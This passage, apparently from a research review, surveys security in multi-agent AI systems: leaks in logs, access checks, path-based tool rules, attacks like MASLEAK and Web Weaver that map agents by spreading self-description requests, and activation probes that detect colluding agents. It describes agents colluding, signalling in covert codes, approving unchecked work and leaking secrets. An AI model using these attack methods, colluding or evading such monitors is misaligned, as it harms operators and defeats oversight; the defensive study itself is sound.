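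Logs can hold even more than messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues sampled 100 tasks per model and found private data in the system logs more often than in the requests agents sent to outside tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent such data to tools in 74% of cases, and its logs contained it in 85%. The logs included the model's written reasoning, so they recorded details that the model had considered but left out of its requests.

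Ending an instance removes its working context but not these records. Anthropic's toolkit stores each sub-agent's transcript in a separate file, which remains intact when the main conversation is compacted into a summary. By default, the toolkit deletes transcripts after 30 days. Until then, anyone with the right access can resume the sub-agent with its full history, including every tool result. The team feature removes its member list when the session ends but leaves the shared task list on disk. Starting a new instance for every task therefore gives an operator little protection against an intruder who can read the disk.

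### Access checks and labels outside the model

Asking agents to keep secrets does little to reduce leaks in the messages between them. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' defence tests, an instruction to respect privacy cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 19%, but leaks in internal channels only from 31% to 29%. A filter on final answers cut leaks there to 1% but had no effect on leaks in internal channels. A firmer approach uses ordinary software to decide what may enter an agent's context.

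Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, applies such a check to a personal assistant that talks to several people and remembers what they tell it. The software labels each remembered fact with its audience, the people who were present when the assistant learned it. Before each reply, the software admits a fact to the context only if

*V* ⊆ *A*

where *V* is the set of people in the current conversation and *A* is the fact's audience. In words, everyone now present must have been present before.

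Suppose the assistant belongs to Maya, and Tom tells it in a private conversation that he plans to resign. The audience of that fact is Maya and Tom. If Priya later joins them in a group conversation, the software leaves the fact out, because she was not in the original audience. A fact from the group conversation can enter a later conversation between Maya and Tom, since both were there. When the software can't tell who is present, it includes only public facts.

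The same rule limits where planted text can reappear. If Tom slips a malicious instruction into his private conversation, it can resurface only in conversations limited to Maya, Tom or both. The instruction can still mislead Maya, so the rule protects secrecy but not accuracy. The rule treats human and AI participants alike, so an operator could use it to decide which sub-agents may receive a stored fact.

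Liu ran 79 artificial scenarios, and no forbidden fact entered a context. Liu acknowledges that this result follows from the rule's construction. The test shows that the software applied the rule correctly, assuming that the messaging system identifies the participants correctly. The software could not check each fact in summaries that combined facts from several audiences, so Liu withheld those summaries from everyone except the owner. All the facts remain in one shared store, so an intruder who reaches the store directly bypasses the check.

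An access check of this kind controls what an agent reads. Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, also controls what agents may do with information after it has passed through several agents. The developer first labels each tool, agent and database to record, for example, whether a source is trusted and how much harm a tool could do. While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph with an arrow for each message, tool call and result. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path in the graph that led to the call with a list of forbidden patterns.

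In one of their examples, a user installs a web search agent from an outside developer. The agent's hidden instructions make it ask a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. The lock agent has permission to do that, and the request looks ordinary. SEAgent's graph shows the whole path:

user → search agent → lock agent → door lock

One of SEAgent's rules forbids any path from an unverified agent to a tool that could do more than minor harm, however many agents lie between them, so SEAgent blocks the command. Rewording the request would not help the attacker, because the rule applies to the path regardless of the wording.

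On AgentDojo, a set of simulated attacks on single agents, attacks succeeded 39% of the time with no defence, 0.8% with IsolateGPT and never with SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in a second set, which included the poisoned databases. These results are strong for the kinds of attack that the rules describe, but SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, so its protection depends on complete rules and correct labels. Ji and colleagues tested the defence for groups of agents only on the door-lock example, so the evidence there is much thinner. They also assume that agents overstep only when outside text prompts them to, but agents that collude on their own initiative could keep to permitted paths.

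Rules about paths can also block legitimate work. In the Harlow example, the orchestrator receives information from the open web and then directs the letter writer. A strict rule against letting unchecked web content influence outgoing email would block the letter, so the operator would have to add an exception or ask a person to approve the letter. This problem would come up often, because almost every path in a star runs through the orchestrator.

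SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks in its main usability test. Its separate memory had mixed effects. In one test, switching it on lowered the share of correct tool calls from 73% to 68% overall, and from 74% to 50% on tasks that needed two tools. In simulations, overall success rose from 72% to 74% on travel work with nine agents and from 52% to 63% on mortgage work with five. Ji and colleagues had switched off SEAgent's rules for those simulations, so the gains come from the separate memory and do not show how much the rules would hinder the agents' work.

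### What partitions do to performance and errors

Dividing information sometimes improves the work. Yu and colleagues explain why with a measure of the information that a summary removes. If *M* is the first agent's full context and *m* is the message it passes on, the gain from using the message instead of the full context is

gain = *H*(*M* | *m*) − *β*Δ

*H*(*M* | *m*) is the information in the context that the message leaves out. Δ is the part of that missing information that would have helped the next agent do its job. *β* measures how much such a loss matters, and Yu and colleagues assume it is larger for more capable models, which are better at finding what they need in a long, cluttered context.

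Suppose the context contains 100 bits of information and the message keeps 10 of them. If two of the 90 bits removed would have helped the next agent, the gain is 90 − 2*β*, which is positive only when *β* is below 45. The same summary can therefore help a weak model and hurt a strong one.

To test this, Yu and colleagues made 18 comparisons across five sets of tasks and three model sizes. They gave a single agent the same list of subtasks that the separate workers received, so that any difference would come from dividing the context rather than from planning the work. Separate contexts helped consistently when the messages kept nearly everything the next worker needed, especially with weaker models. The advantage shrank or reversed when the messages lost useful details, especially with stronger models.

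Long chains have an extra weakness because a message may contain everything the second worker needs but omit a detail that only the fourth worker will need. The second worker then can't pass that detail on. In the Harlow example, the accounts analyst might leave out a pension debt that doesn't change the valuation but should have changed the wording of the letter.

Larger comparisons also find that the effect depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs in 260 configurations, with the same tools and computing budget. A team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, every multi-agent design did worse, by 39% to 70%. Extra agents also tended to hurt when a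 single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Partitioning may therefore reduce performance more as models improve, because the operator gives up more of what a single agent could do.

Sharing less can also remove the time saved by working in parallel. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) tested pairs of agents on computer tasks. With a common record of findings, a pair finished 1.54 times as fast as a single agent when it ran on GPT-6 Astra, and 2.02 times as fast on Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers then separately tested making the agents wait until a subtask was complete before publishing results, hiding who was working on what, and replacing the record with direct messages. Each change reduced the speed to between 0.82 and 1.09 times that of a single agent. Direct messages left no lasting record to consult or correct, so the agents missed more of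 each other's findings.

Agents do some tasks better with less information, though. *When Context Hurts* (2026) tested teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 instances on ten design tasks with different amounts of shared background. The background improved results on tasks that called for agreement on one answer but worsened them on others. An operator who wants several independent ideas may therefore lose little by separating the agents that produce them.

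Partitions affect accuracy as well as speed. Shen and colleagues arranged six GPT-3.5 agents in networks that ranged from a chain to a fully linked group, and gave them multiple-choice questions. They took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and checked whether the group's answer changed. The wrong answer's effect was up to 19% smaller in the chain than in the fully linked group. They then took 500 questions that the group had got wrong and gave one agent the right answer. This had a 10.5% larger effect in the fully linked group than in the chain. Accuracy was highest in networks between the two extremes.

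The models are old and the questions are simple, so the percentages may not carry over to current agents. The trade-off probably does, because a link that carries one agent's mistake to another can also carry a correction. Kim and colleagues found that agents that worked separately and then pooled their results multiplied errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a central coordinator checked the work. Isolation prevented the agents from misleading each other but left nobody to catch their mistakes. A coordinator can catch them, but it is again the agent that would reveal the most if captured or probed.

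Privacy filters can also reduce how many tasks agents complete. El Yagoubi and colleagues built a prototype that removed private fields the recipient did not need from messages and memory. Over 120 tasks, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell modestly, from 78.6% to 73.9%. In another 50 tasks they banned all sharing of sensitive data, which can make the work impossible, and completion fell to between 35% and 65%.

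### Who keeps the whole picture

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) examined a design in which specialist agents see only the orchestrator's narrow requests. If the overseer sees no more than the specialists do, joint wrongdoing can go unnoticed because each piece looks harmless on its own. The operator can avoid this by recording how the agents' work fits together while keeping the agents blind to one another.

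Such a record needs identifiers for each instance, for whatever started it, and for the overall task, along with what each instance read and sent. The agents don't need to see the identifiers. Anthropic's toolkit already gives each sub-agent an identifier and marks its messages with the identifier of the request that started it. Liu's system saves the exact context for each reply and records where every remembered fact came from.

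If Harlow's managers learned of the £40 million limit, the operator could search the record for every instance whose context had contained it. The search might show that only the orchestrator had the limit, or that a careless request had passed it to the letter writer. Without linked records, the operator would have four transcripts and no reliable way to tell that they belonged to the same task.

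The links often stop where another company's system begins. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts Agent2Agent, says version 1.0 lets a caller list the tasks in a conversation that it has permission to see. If the remote agent hands part of the work to a third company, the first company may never learn of it. There may therefore be no complete record of the task, even if each company has complete logs of its own agents.

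However, a linked record is itself a single point of capture. It can be more valuable to an intruder than the orchestrator, whose context covers one task and contains mostly summaries. The record covers many tasks in full and remains after the agents stop running. An intruder who copies it gets the contents of every compartment and learns how they connect.

An operator can make that harder by storing the identifiers separately from the text, so that an investigator can trace a path without opening every message. It can also divide the decryption key between two people, so that neither can read the text alone. It can delete old records sooner, although investigators would then have fewer of them to examine if they discovered a problem late. None of this removes the risk, since an intruder who obtained only the identifiers would still learn which agents work together.

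Still, a log that no agent can read is safer than an orchestrator with the same information. A malicious web page can hijack an agent that reads it, whereas stealing the log requires breaking into a separate system. The operator loses much of this advantage if another AI agent monitors the log, which may be necessary when there is too much text for people to read. That monitor would know more than any other instance, and it would read anything attackers had managed to send to the others.

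## What questioning one agent reveals about the others

An outsider who can't see an operator's logs may still be able to talk to its agents. For example, a customer can type a request into a website and read the reply without seeing which agents worked on it. Several research teams have tested how much of a multi-agent system such a person can reconstruct. They treat the questioner as an attacker and assume the operator wants to keep the agents' roles and links private, partly because a good design is expensive to develop and easy to copy. An operator that suspects its own agents of colluding could use some of the same methods on them.

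### A question that passes from agent to agent

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, attacked systems in which each agent, like a cut-out in a spy network, reads only the output of the agents directly before it and cannot see how the others are set up. The attacker can send text to the first agent and read the last agent's output, but cannot see anything in between. Ordinary questioning fails because the first agent's answer goes to the second agent, not to the attacker.

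The MASLEAK attack is based on an idea from computer worms. The attacker writes a request for each agent to describe itself, then pass on the request with all the answers so far. If every agent complies, the last one returns a list describing every agent in the system. The attacker can also ask each agent which others send it work, and use the answers to map how the agents are connected.

Wang and colleagues generated 810 applications in software, finance and medicine, each with three to six agents arranged in one of five topologies. They report an average success rate of 87% for extracting the instructions given to each agent and, in most cases, 92% for extracting the structure of the whole system. The attack typically needed fewer than ten queries.

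The 87% seems to measure how similar the recovered text was to the original, since it matches the average similarity score for applications that ran on GPT-4o. On a stricter test that counted only text recovered word for word, the attack obtained 72% of system instructions and 80% of task instructions from GPT-4o, and 57% and 64% from the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It was less reliable at identifying each agent's tools, with average scores between 35% and 71% depending on the model, and it found the number of agents most easily.

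The attack also worked on applications outside the synthetic set. Wang and colleagues ran ten public examples built with CrewAI, a framework for multi-agent systems, and had PhD students build ten more on Coze, a commercial platform. The scores, averaged over all the kinds of information they sought, were 79% for CrewAI and 81% for Coze. They recovered almost complete topologies. One CrewAI application, for writing screenplays, scored only 23% overall. None of the applications was a company's private product, so the results do not show how well the attack would work against an operator that had prepared for it.

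### Three places to stop a leak

Wang and colleagues break the chance of success into three parts:

*P*(extraction) = *P*(the request reaches the agent) × *P*(the agent discloses) × *P*(the disclosure survives to the output)

Suppose five agents work in a chain and an attacker wants the third agent's instructions. Each of the other four passes on what it receives with probability 0.9, and the third agent answers the question with probability 0.8. The request must get through two agents, and the answer must then get through two more:

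0.9² × 0.8 × 0.9² ≈ 0.52

Training the third agent to answer only 40% of the time would halve the attacker's chance to 0.26. Making the other four agents less willing to forward text would reduce it much more. If each forwards text with probability 0.5, the chance falls to 0.5² × 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.05. The target's position in the chain doesn't affect this chance, because the other four agents always have to forward either the request or the answer.

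An intermediary that passes on whatever it receives is a poor cut-out. Unlike a bookseller who passes on parcels unopened, an AI agent may follow any instructions it finds in the material it receives.

One strict intermediary can protect the whole chain. If one of the four lets through only 5% of such text while the other three still pass on 90%, the attacker's chance is 0.9³ × 0.05 × 0.8, or about 3%. Over ten independent attempts, that would rise to about 25%. The intermediary is therefore better as an ordinary program that forwards only a few fixed fields, such as a price and a date. Because such a program removes everything else every time, repeating the question does not help the attacker. However, the program may also remove details that a later agent needs, a drawback that Yu and colleagues found with summaries.

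The experiments support the emphasis on forwarding. Wang and colleagues adapted four older single-agent attacks to spread between agents. These scored between 1% and 9% overall, compared with 74% for MASLEAK on the same applications. When the researchers removed the part of MASLEAK that keeps answers intact on the way to the output, all of MASLEAK's scores fell below 35%.

A layout that limits the damage from capture can still do badly against questioning. In a chain of nine, a capture exposes at most three members, but everything has to pass through every later member to reach the output. With GPT-4o, the MASLEAK attack scored an average of 92% in chains, 83% in stars and 70% in trees. The ranking depends on the model, and with Qwen-2.5-72B the attack scored lower in chains (68%) than in stars (79%).

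These models date from 2024, but *Just Ask* (2026) reports extracting system instructions from all 41 models tested, and advises developers to treat such instructions as public. That result concerns only the middle term of the formula, because the attacker could question each model directly. It is still a good reason to keep passwords and the names of other agents out of an agent's instructions.

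### Why a map is worth having

Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, mapped systems from the outside as the first stage of a larger attack. They asked the agents what their roles were, where their work came from and where it went next, then had a language model combine the answers from several rounds. They tested three frameworks, each with five topologies, all on GPT-4o.

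They scored the maps with F1, a measure that combines the share of an attacker's guesses that are right with the share of the true items the attacker finds. If a system has ten links and an attacker names ten, eight of them correctly, the F1 is 0.8. The average score for agents and links together was 0.94. Chains were the easiest to map, at 0.98 or higher, and stars the hardest, at about 0.90 to 0.91. Some of this accuracy may come from guesswork, because the language model also filled in obvious gaps with plausible roles and links.

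Such a map helps an attacker choose where to attack, even though it contains no secrets about any particular task. Liang and colleagues tried to pass a command from an agent that reads outside material to one with permission to run programs. In a chain built with the Magentic-One framework and GPT-4o, harmful commands succeeded in 42% of trials when the attacker had the map, and in 4% when the attacker had no map and spread the command as widely as possible.

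### Recognising a sender by style

An operator could remove the sender's name from every message to keep someone who captures an agent from identifying its contacts. In *Web Weaver*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this hides from an attacker who controls any single agent, which need not be the orchestrator.

A trained classifier predicted who wrote a message from its meaning, vocabulary and style, including word length, punctuation, and the share of digits and capital letters. In the Harlow Foods example, a message full of profit margins probably came from the accounts analyst, whatever name was on it. The classifier's F1 was 0.88 on commonsense questions, 0.95 on school mathematics, and 0.96 and 0.98 on two sets of statements designed to test accuracy and bias.

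All the agents in each test ran on the same model, so the differences between them must have come largely from their instructions. For example, one agent's job was to argue against the majority, while another turned the final decision into structured data. A classifier would have far fewer differences to use if the agents also had the same instructions.

Recognising senders reveals only the captured agent's own contacts. Web Weaver can extend the map in two ways:

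- **Actively:** the captured agent asks its contacts for their past messages and asks them to pass the request on. The classifier then identifies the senders of those messages too.
- **Passively:** a second model, trained on the topologies of other systems, estimates the missing links. It starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a likely-looking network, while keeping the links that the attacker has already observed.

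The active method scored between 0.87 and 1.00 for the whole network, and the passive method between 0.79 and 0.82. On the commonsense questions, every link the active method reported was real, but it missed almost a quarter of the real links. The passive method sends no messages for a filter to block.

Xiong and colleagues used four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and groups of five to 20 agents. Accuracy stayed high as the groups grew. They also checked a 70-billion-parameter model and found it at least as easy to map, which they attribute to larger models keeping more closely to their assigned roles.

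The scores for whole networks are less certain than they look. The main results give the active method a score of 1.00 on the two sets of statements, but the appendix's breakdown by topology gives F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.96 for the same sets. Some F1 scores in the appendix are also lower than both the precision and the recall they combine, which is impossible. The evidence that style identifies senders does not depend on these figures.

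Web Weaver also makes the strong assumptions that the attacker already knows which agents take part and has labelled conversations from comparable agents to train on. Xiong and colleagues have in mind universities whose agents collaborate on research. One university could record the others' agents in one project and use the recordings to map another project. A stranger who hijacks a company's web reader would usually have neither a list of the agents nor such recordings.

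An operator investigating its own agents has both. If it has renamed the agents to stop them from recognising former partners, a classifier could help it work out which agent sent a message even without the key to the names. But the same result suggests that renaming may not work, since an agent might also recognise a former partner by style. Xiong and colleagues tested a trained classifier and did not test whether agents can do this unaided.

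The passive method works best when a new system resembles those it learned from. *Agent Harness Distillation* (2026) notes that earlier attacks mainly targeted topologies fixed before the task began, and that topologies that change during a task are much harder to recover. Many current systems start sub-agents as they need them, so the high scores may not carry over to them.

### How far defences lowered the leakage

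Most of the defences that Wang and colleagues tried were designed for a single agent. The researchers warned agents about malicious instructions, repeated the task after the input, or placed markers around the input to show it was data. In a separate test, they told agents to refuse harmful requests. None of these defences stopped the attack. Two detectors did little better, missing 82% and 72% of attacks.

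Filtering out agents' names and identifiers works better against direct questions. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, such a filter reduced the MASLEAK attack almost to zero but did not stop Web Weaver, which doesn't rely on names. Xiong and colleagues also gave the other agents LLaMA Guard, a model that screens messages for unsafe content. The active method's scores fell only modestly, but its requests had been adapted to get past refusals. With an unadapted request, the scores were between 0.56 and 0.69.

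Newer defences are designed to mislead the attacker. They respond to the attack in *CIA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which gets a system to reveal its agents' intermediate answers and then looks for pairs that depend closely on each other. If one agent's answer builds on another's, the two are probably linked. *Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds decoy links that carry plausible but unnecessary messages.

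| Defence | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about malicious instructions | System instructions recovered word for word | 62% | 46% |
| Repeating the task after the input | System instructions recovered word for word | 62% | 46% |
| Markers around the input | System instructions recovered word for word | 62% | 48% |
| Telling agents to refuse | Similarity of MASLEAK's map to the real one | 0.90 | 0.80 |
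| LLaMA Guard | Web Weaver's average F1 for the network | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Decoy links | CIA's F1 for links | 0.87 | 0.62 |

Attackers who tried to discard the decoys did worse, with an F1 of about 0.5, because they also threw away many real messages. Adding three decoy links used about 1,000 more tokens per task. Accuracy barely changed in most tests, although it fell by about two percentage points on difficult science questions in star networks.

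Decoys make the attacker's map less accurate, but they also weaken the compartments. An agent writes each decoy message from its real output, so the recipient sees material it would not otherwise have received. Each decoy also gives the recipient another contact that a captor could discover. Adding three decoy links to the line of nine raises the average number of members that one capture exposes from 2.8 to 3.4.

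*Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving the real messages alone. Its system, MIRAGE, rewrites only what outsiders see, so that it points to a false topology. The paper measures the result with AUROC, the chance that an attacker's method scores a linked pair of agents higher than an unlinked pair. Guessing scores 0.5. The attack scored 0.64 to 0.68 against MIRAGE, compared with 0.70 to 0.81 against warnings or markers. As Cheung and colleagues point out, MIRAGE offers no protection if the attacker obtains the original messages, which is what happens when someone captures an agent.

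Liang and colleagues' own defence, T-Guard, restricts what an agent may do when its trust score falls. It blocked about 95% of their attempts to spread commands, but they did not test it against the mapping stage. Restricting permissions in this way may be the better defence, since it still protects the system after an attacker has learned its layout.

### Knowing the roles without knowing the secrets

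The instructions and links that these attacks recover usually stay the same from one task to the next, and are separate from what the agents know about a particular task. An attacker who mapped the Harlow Foods system would learn that it had an accounts analyst and a letter writer, but not that the buyer would go up to £40 million. Scores for recovering a topology therefore don't measure how much confidential data an attacker could get.

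Other experiments measure leaks of private data directly. *Topology Matters* (2025) places an attacking agent among the others and has it draw out their private information through seemingly normal conversation. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) reports that up to 56% of negotiating agents in a test leaked private information despite explicit instructions not to. In such tests the attacker is already a participant and can press for an answer. Someone who reads only the final output is less likely to find private data, because in the two-agent systems that El Yagoubi and colleagues tested, it appeared far more often in internal messages than in final answers.

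An attacker can also combine answers that are harmless on their own. Suppose Harlow's managers learn from one agent that the opening offer is £32 million, and from another that the buyer has set aside 25% more than its opening offer. Neither agent mentioned the £40 million limit, but the managers can work it out. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* cites research in which prompting agents to reason step by step blocked only 31% to 39% of such reconstructions. Checking each agent's answers separately would miss the problem, so the operator needs to consider what one person could learn from all the agents together.

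Intentions are even harder to discover by questioning. An agent's role describes what it is meant to do, which may differ from what it intends to do. If two colluding agents communicate through a relay, even an honest relay can report their purpose only if their messages mention it. The map would not show whether they are colluding either, because they may be using a link that the operator set up for ordinary work.

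An agent may also guess, since language models sometimes invent tools or colleagues that do not exist. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by repeating their questions and keeping what the answers had in common. Repetition works reasonably well for fixed instructions, which an agent can read in its context each time. It is a weaker check on what another agent intends, because the questioned agent may have nothing in its context about this and may repeat the same plausible guess. Other copies of the model may guess the same way, so their answers are not independent confirmation.

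## What one agent's internal activations reveal about collusion

An operator that runs its own models can look for collusion by checking whether the agents' activations (the model's intermediate calculations) resemble those of known colluders. Several research teams built such detectors in 2026, and some separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly in tests. But these detectors score every agent and then compare the scores, so the results do not show that one agent's activations would identify its partners. Much of the detectors' success also seems to come from detecting an instruction to collude, whether or not the agent followed it.

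### How a probe produces a score

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Rose, Cullen and colleagues trained activation probes on simulated committees of four agents, two of which had secret instructions to push the vote towards a particular option. They recorded each agent's activations at the last token of its public messages, in five layers near the middle of the model. In Qwen3-32B, one of the models they used, each layer produces a list of 5,120 numbers per token.

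They labelled each agent's list "colluder" or "honest" and rescaled the numbers so that each had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then fitted a logistic regression, which finds how much weight to give each number so that the weighted total separates the two labels. These weights, scaled to a length of 1, form a direction *d*. A new agent *j* with rescaled activations *z*ⱼ gets the score

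*s*ⱼ = *z*ⱼ · *d*

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose there are only three numbers and *d* is (0.6, 0, 0.8). An agent with activations (1.5, −0.5, 2) scores 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.5, and one with (−0.5, 1, 0.5) scores 0.1. The first agent's activations look more like those of the colluders in the training data, but its score is not the probability that it is colluding.

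Researchers usually report the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random collusion case scores higher than a random honest one. But an operator also has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm, so recall at a 1% false alarm rate is often more informative. This is the share of collusion cases the detector catches when the threshold is set so that 1% of honest cases trigger an alarm.

### Searching for a group of unknown size

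A high score for one agent doesn't show whether it has partners. To detect collusion, the operator has to compare two hypotheses about all the agents together:

- *H*₀: no agents are colluding.
- *H*₁: some subgroup *G* of two or more agents is colluding.

*H*₁ covers many possibilities, because *n* agents can form 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 such subgroups. There are 11 for four agents, 247 for eight and more than a million for 20. Rose and colleagues' framework, HELIOS, handles this with the generalised likelihood ratio:

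Λ(*X*) = [max over *G* and *θ* of *p*_G(*X* | *θ*)] ÷ [max over *θ* of *p*₀(*X* | *θ*)]

*X* is the evidence from all the agents, such as their scores. *p*_G is the probability of that evidence if group *G* is colluding, and *p*₀ is its probability if nobody is. *θ* stands for unknown details, such as how much collusion raises a score. The operator finds the colluding group that would best explain the scores, then divides the probability of the scores under that explanation by their probability under the best explanation without collusion. If the ratio is above a threshold, the operator raises an alarm.

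Under simplified assumptions, this formula leads to two easy tests. Peak Suspicion uses the highest individual score, which works well when one colluder stands out. Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which works well when two of four agents stand out equally.

If honest scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, accepting a 5% false alarm rate gives thresholds of about 2.2 for Peak Suspicion and 2.4 for Deception Split.

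| Scores of the four agents | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 | 3.0 (alarm) | 1.6 (no alarm) |
| 1.8, 1.7, −0.8, −0.9 | 1.8 (no alarm) | 2.6 (alarm) |

Each test catches a case that the other misses. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is the most powerful for every group size and signal strength, and they think it likely, though they have not proved it, that none exists. The same problem arises when combining scores over time. If agents collude rarely but give a strong signal when they do, the operator should look at the highest score in the conversation. If they give a weak signal in every round, the operator should add up the scores.

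Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that Deception Split, which assumes two colluders, worked best with two and collapsed with larger groups. One of their own tests searches groups of every size and compares the average score inside each group with the average outside it. The test has to check only *n* − 1 groups, because the most suspicious group of any given size is the agents with the highest scores.

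### From committee votes to a card game

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test whether probes trained on one kind of collusion recognise other kinds. The training part, Core, has 50 committee decisions from 17 fields. In one, a hospital committee must choose which of two patients gets a liver, and two members know that a major donor wants it to go to the weaker candidate. Those two members agree on their arguments in a private channel before the public discussion. The researchers ran each decision with and without colluders, and kept the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders had clearly coordinated and voted as instructed.

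They then tried the probes, without retraining them, on two other parts, Transfer and Stego. Transfer has six kinds of task, such as slipping a security flaw past code reviewers or slanting a news story. Stego is a blackjack game in which one player tracks the cards and signals to a partner when to bet heavily. Each pair invents its own code in private. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant that the partner should sit out the next hand.

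Rose and colleagues compared five ways of combining the evidence from the four agents. The table gives the AUROC of the best and worst on each model.

| Model | Transfer, best | Card game, best | Card game, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

For every model, the best probe scored 0.99 or 1.00 on the card game, which is impressive because the probes were trained only on committees. But the best method differed between models, and one method, Deception Split, did worse than guessing on GPT-OSS-20B. An operator facing a new kind of collusion would not know in advance which method to use.

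Reading the conversation was less reliable. Rose and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 examples from the committees, roughly the information the probes had learned from, and it caught 11 of the 20 card-counting pairs. With examples of card counting, it caught all 20 with no false alarms. The signals were therefore visible in the text, but the reader had to know what kind to look for.

A detector with a high AUROC can also miss most collusion when false alarms must be rare. On Transfer, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of collusion runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Even that figure is uncertain, because Transfer has at most 36 honest runs, as Mohsin and Rahman point out. One false alarm in 36 runs is already a rate of almost 3%.

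The probes did much worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues used a task in which two agents had to approve or reject each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it to check. At least one agent colluded by approving the work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. The agents described the coordination in their explanations and later reflections in only two of those rounds. The best of the five methods had an AUROC of 0.73, another had 0.64, and the other three were no better than guessing. A second test of uninstructed collusion also gave mixed results, but only four agents in it did what the researchers were looking for.

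Rose and colleagues caution that some of the 229 approvals may have been poor judgement rather than deliberate collusion. The text may also have contained more evidence than their count suggests. Mohsin and Rahman examined published episodes from the original version of this task, where the agents discussed the scheme openly in their channel. A word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.89 on those episodes, while Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50.

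### Told to collude, or deciding to

Every colluder in NARCBench had secret instructions to collude, and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instructions, without detecting whether an agent was following them. Rose and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the wording and keeping the instructions out of the messages all agents received. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But the activations at the end of a message depend on everything in the agent's context, which for colluders still included the instructions.

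Mohsin and Rahman investigated this with 2,500 simulated committee discussions and 1,476 simulated code reviews. Most of the agents ran on Qwen3-14B. The committees considered the same 50 decisions as NARCBench, but had three to eight members, who held four rounds of discussion and then voted.

As one control, Mohsin and Rahman scored each committee before it voted. NARCBench scores its committees afterwards, when the result can reveal the colluders. On Mohsin and Rahman's data, a rule that flagged any vote for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing beforehand. They also counted every attempt to collude, because leaving out the failures would make detection easier.

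Another control added refusers, agents that received the same instructions and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note saying they had decided not to take part. Nearly all of them told their would-be partners that they refused. A probe that detects collusion should give refusers low scores. But when Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on their own data using the NARCBench method, it separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of only 0.46, no better than guessing.

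The researchers trained a new probe with refusers among the honest examples, and the AUROC rose to 1.00. But the probe could have learned to detect instructions that had no refusal note. To check, they removed the instructions, the note and the private messages, and recomputed the activations for the same public messages. The AUROC fell to 0.61.

Part of this drop may have occurred because the probe was not trained on contexts with that material missing. The drop was also smaller in other tests, where the AUROC without the instructions was 0.75 on code review, and 0.77 and 0.80 for committees on two larger models. The probe therefore relied mostly, but not entirely, on the instructions.

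In some episodes, the colluders ignored their instructions, making no private deal and not voting for the target. The probe still raised an alarm in 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% when colluders acted on their instructions and 5% when the agents were refusers.

To isolate the decision to collude, Mohsin and Rahman gave a new set of agents identical instructions that ended by leaving the choice to them. Some joined the scheme and others refused. Because both groups had the same instructions, a probe trained to tell the two groups apart could not rely on them. It separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 even after the researchers removed the instructions.

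This is good evidence that the activations contain some trace of the decision, but the probe worked poorly as an alarm. At a 1% false alarm rate, the basic probe caught 19% of collusion attempts before the vote. A version trained on more kinds of honest agent caught 45%, while training on more agents that had joined the collusion did not help. The probe's worst false alarms came from agents that had coordinated privately for honest reasons, so it may partly detect agreement with a partner rather than an intention to deceive.

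In the remaining control, no prompt mentioned collusion. Mohsin and Rahman trained one copy of the model on colluders' replies, without the instructions that had produced them, and another on honest coordinators' replies. In a pilot, agents running on the colluders' copy voted for the target 96% of the time, and those running on the honest copy never did. The probe trained with refusers still distinguished the two groups of agents with an AUROC of 0.995.

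| Agents compared | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instructions removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Joiners and refusers with identical instructions | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents with the goal in their weights and honestly trained agents | 0.995 | 0.93 |

The result for goals in the weights suggests that the probe can detect a collusive goal even when there are no instructions to read. But the probe may have picked up some other trace of the colluders' replies, and the test covered only ten decisions. The earlier alarm threshold did not transfer either. At that threshold, the probe trained with refusers flagged every group with the collusive goal, but also 21% of the groups that ran on the honest copy. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of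 the colluding groups.

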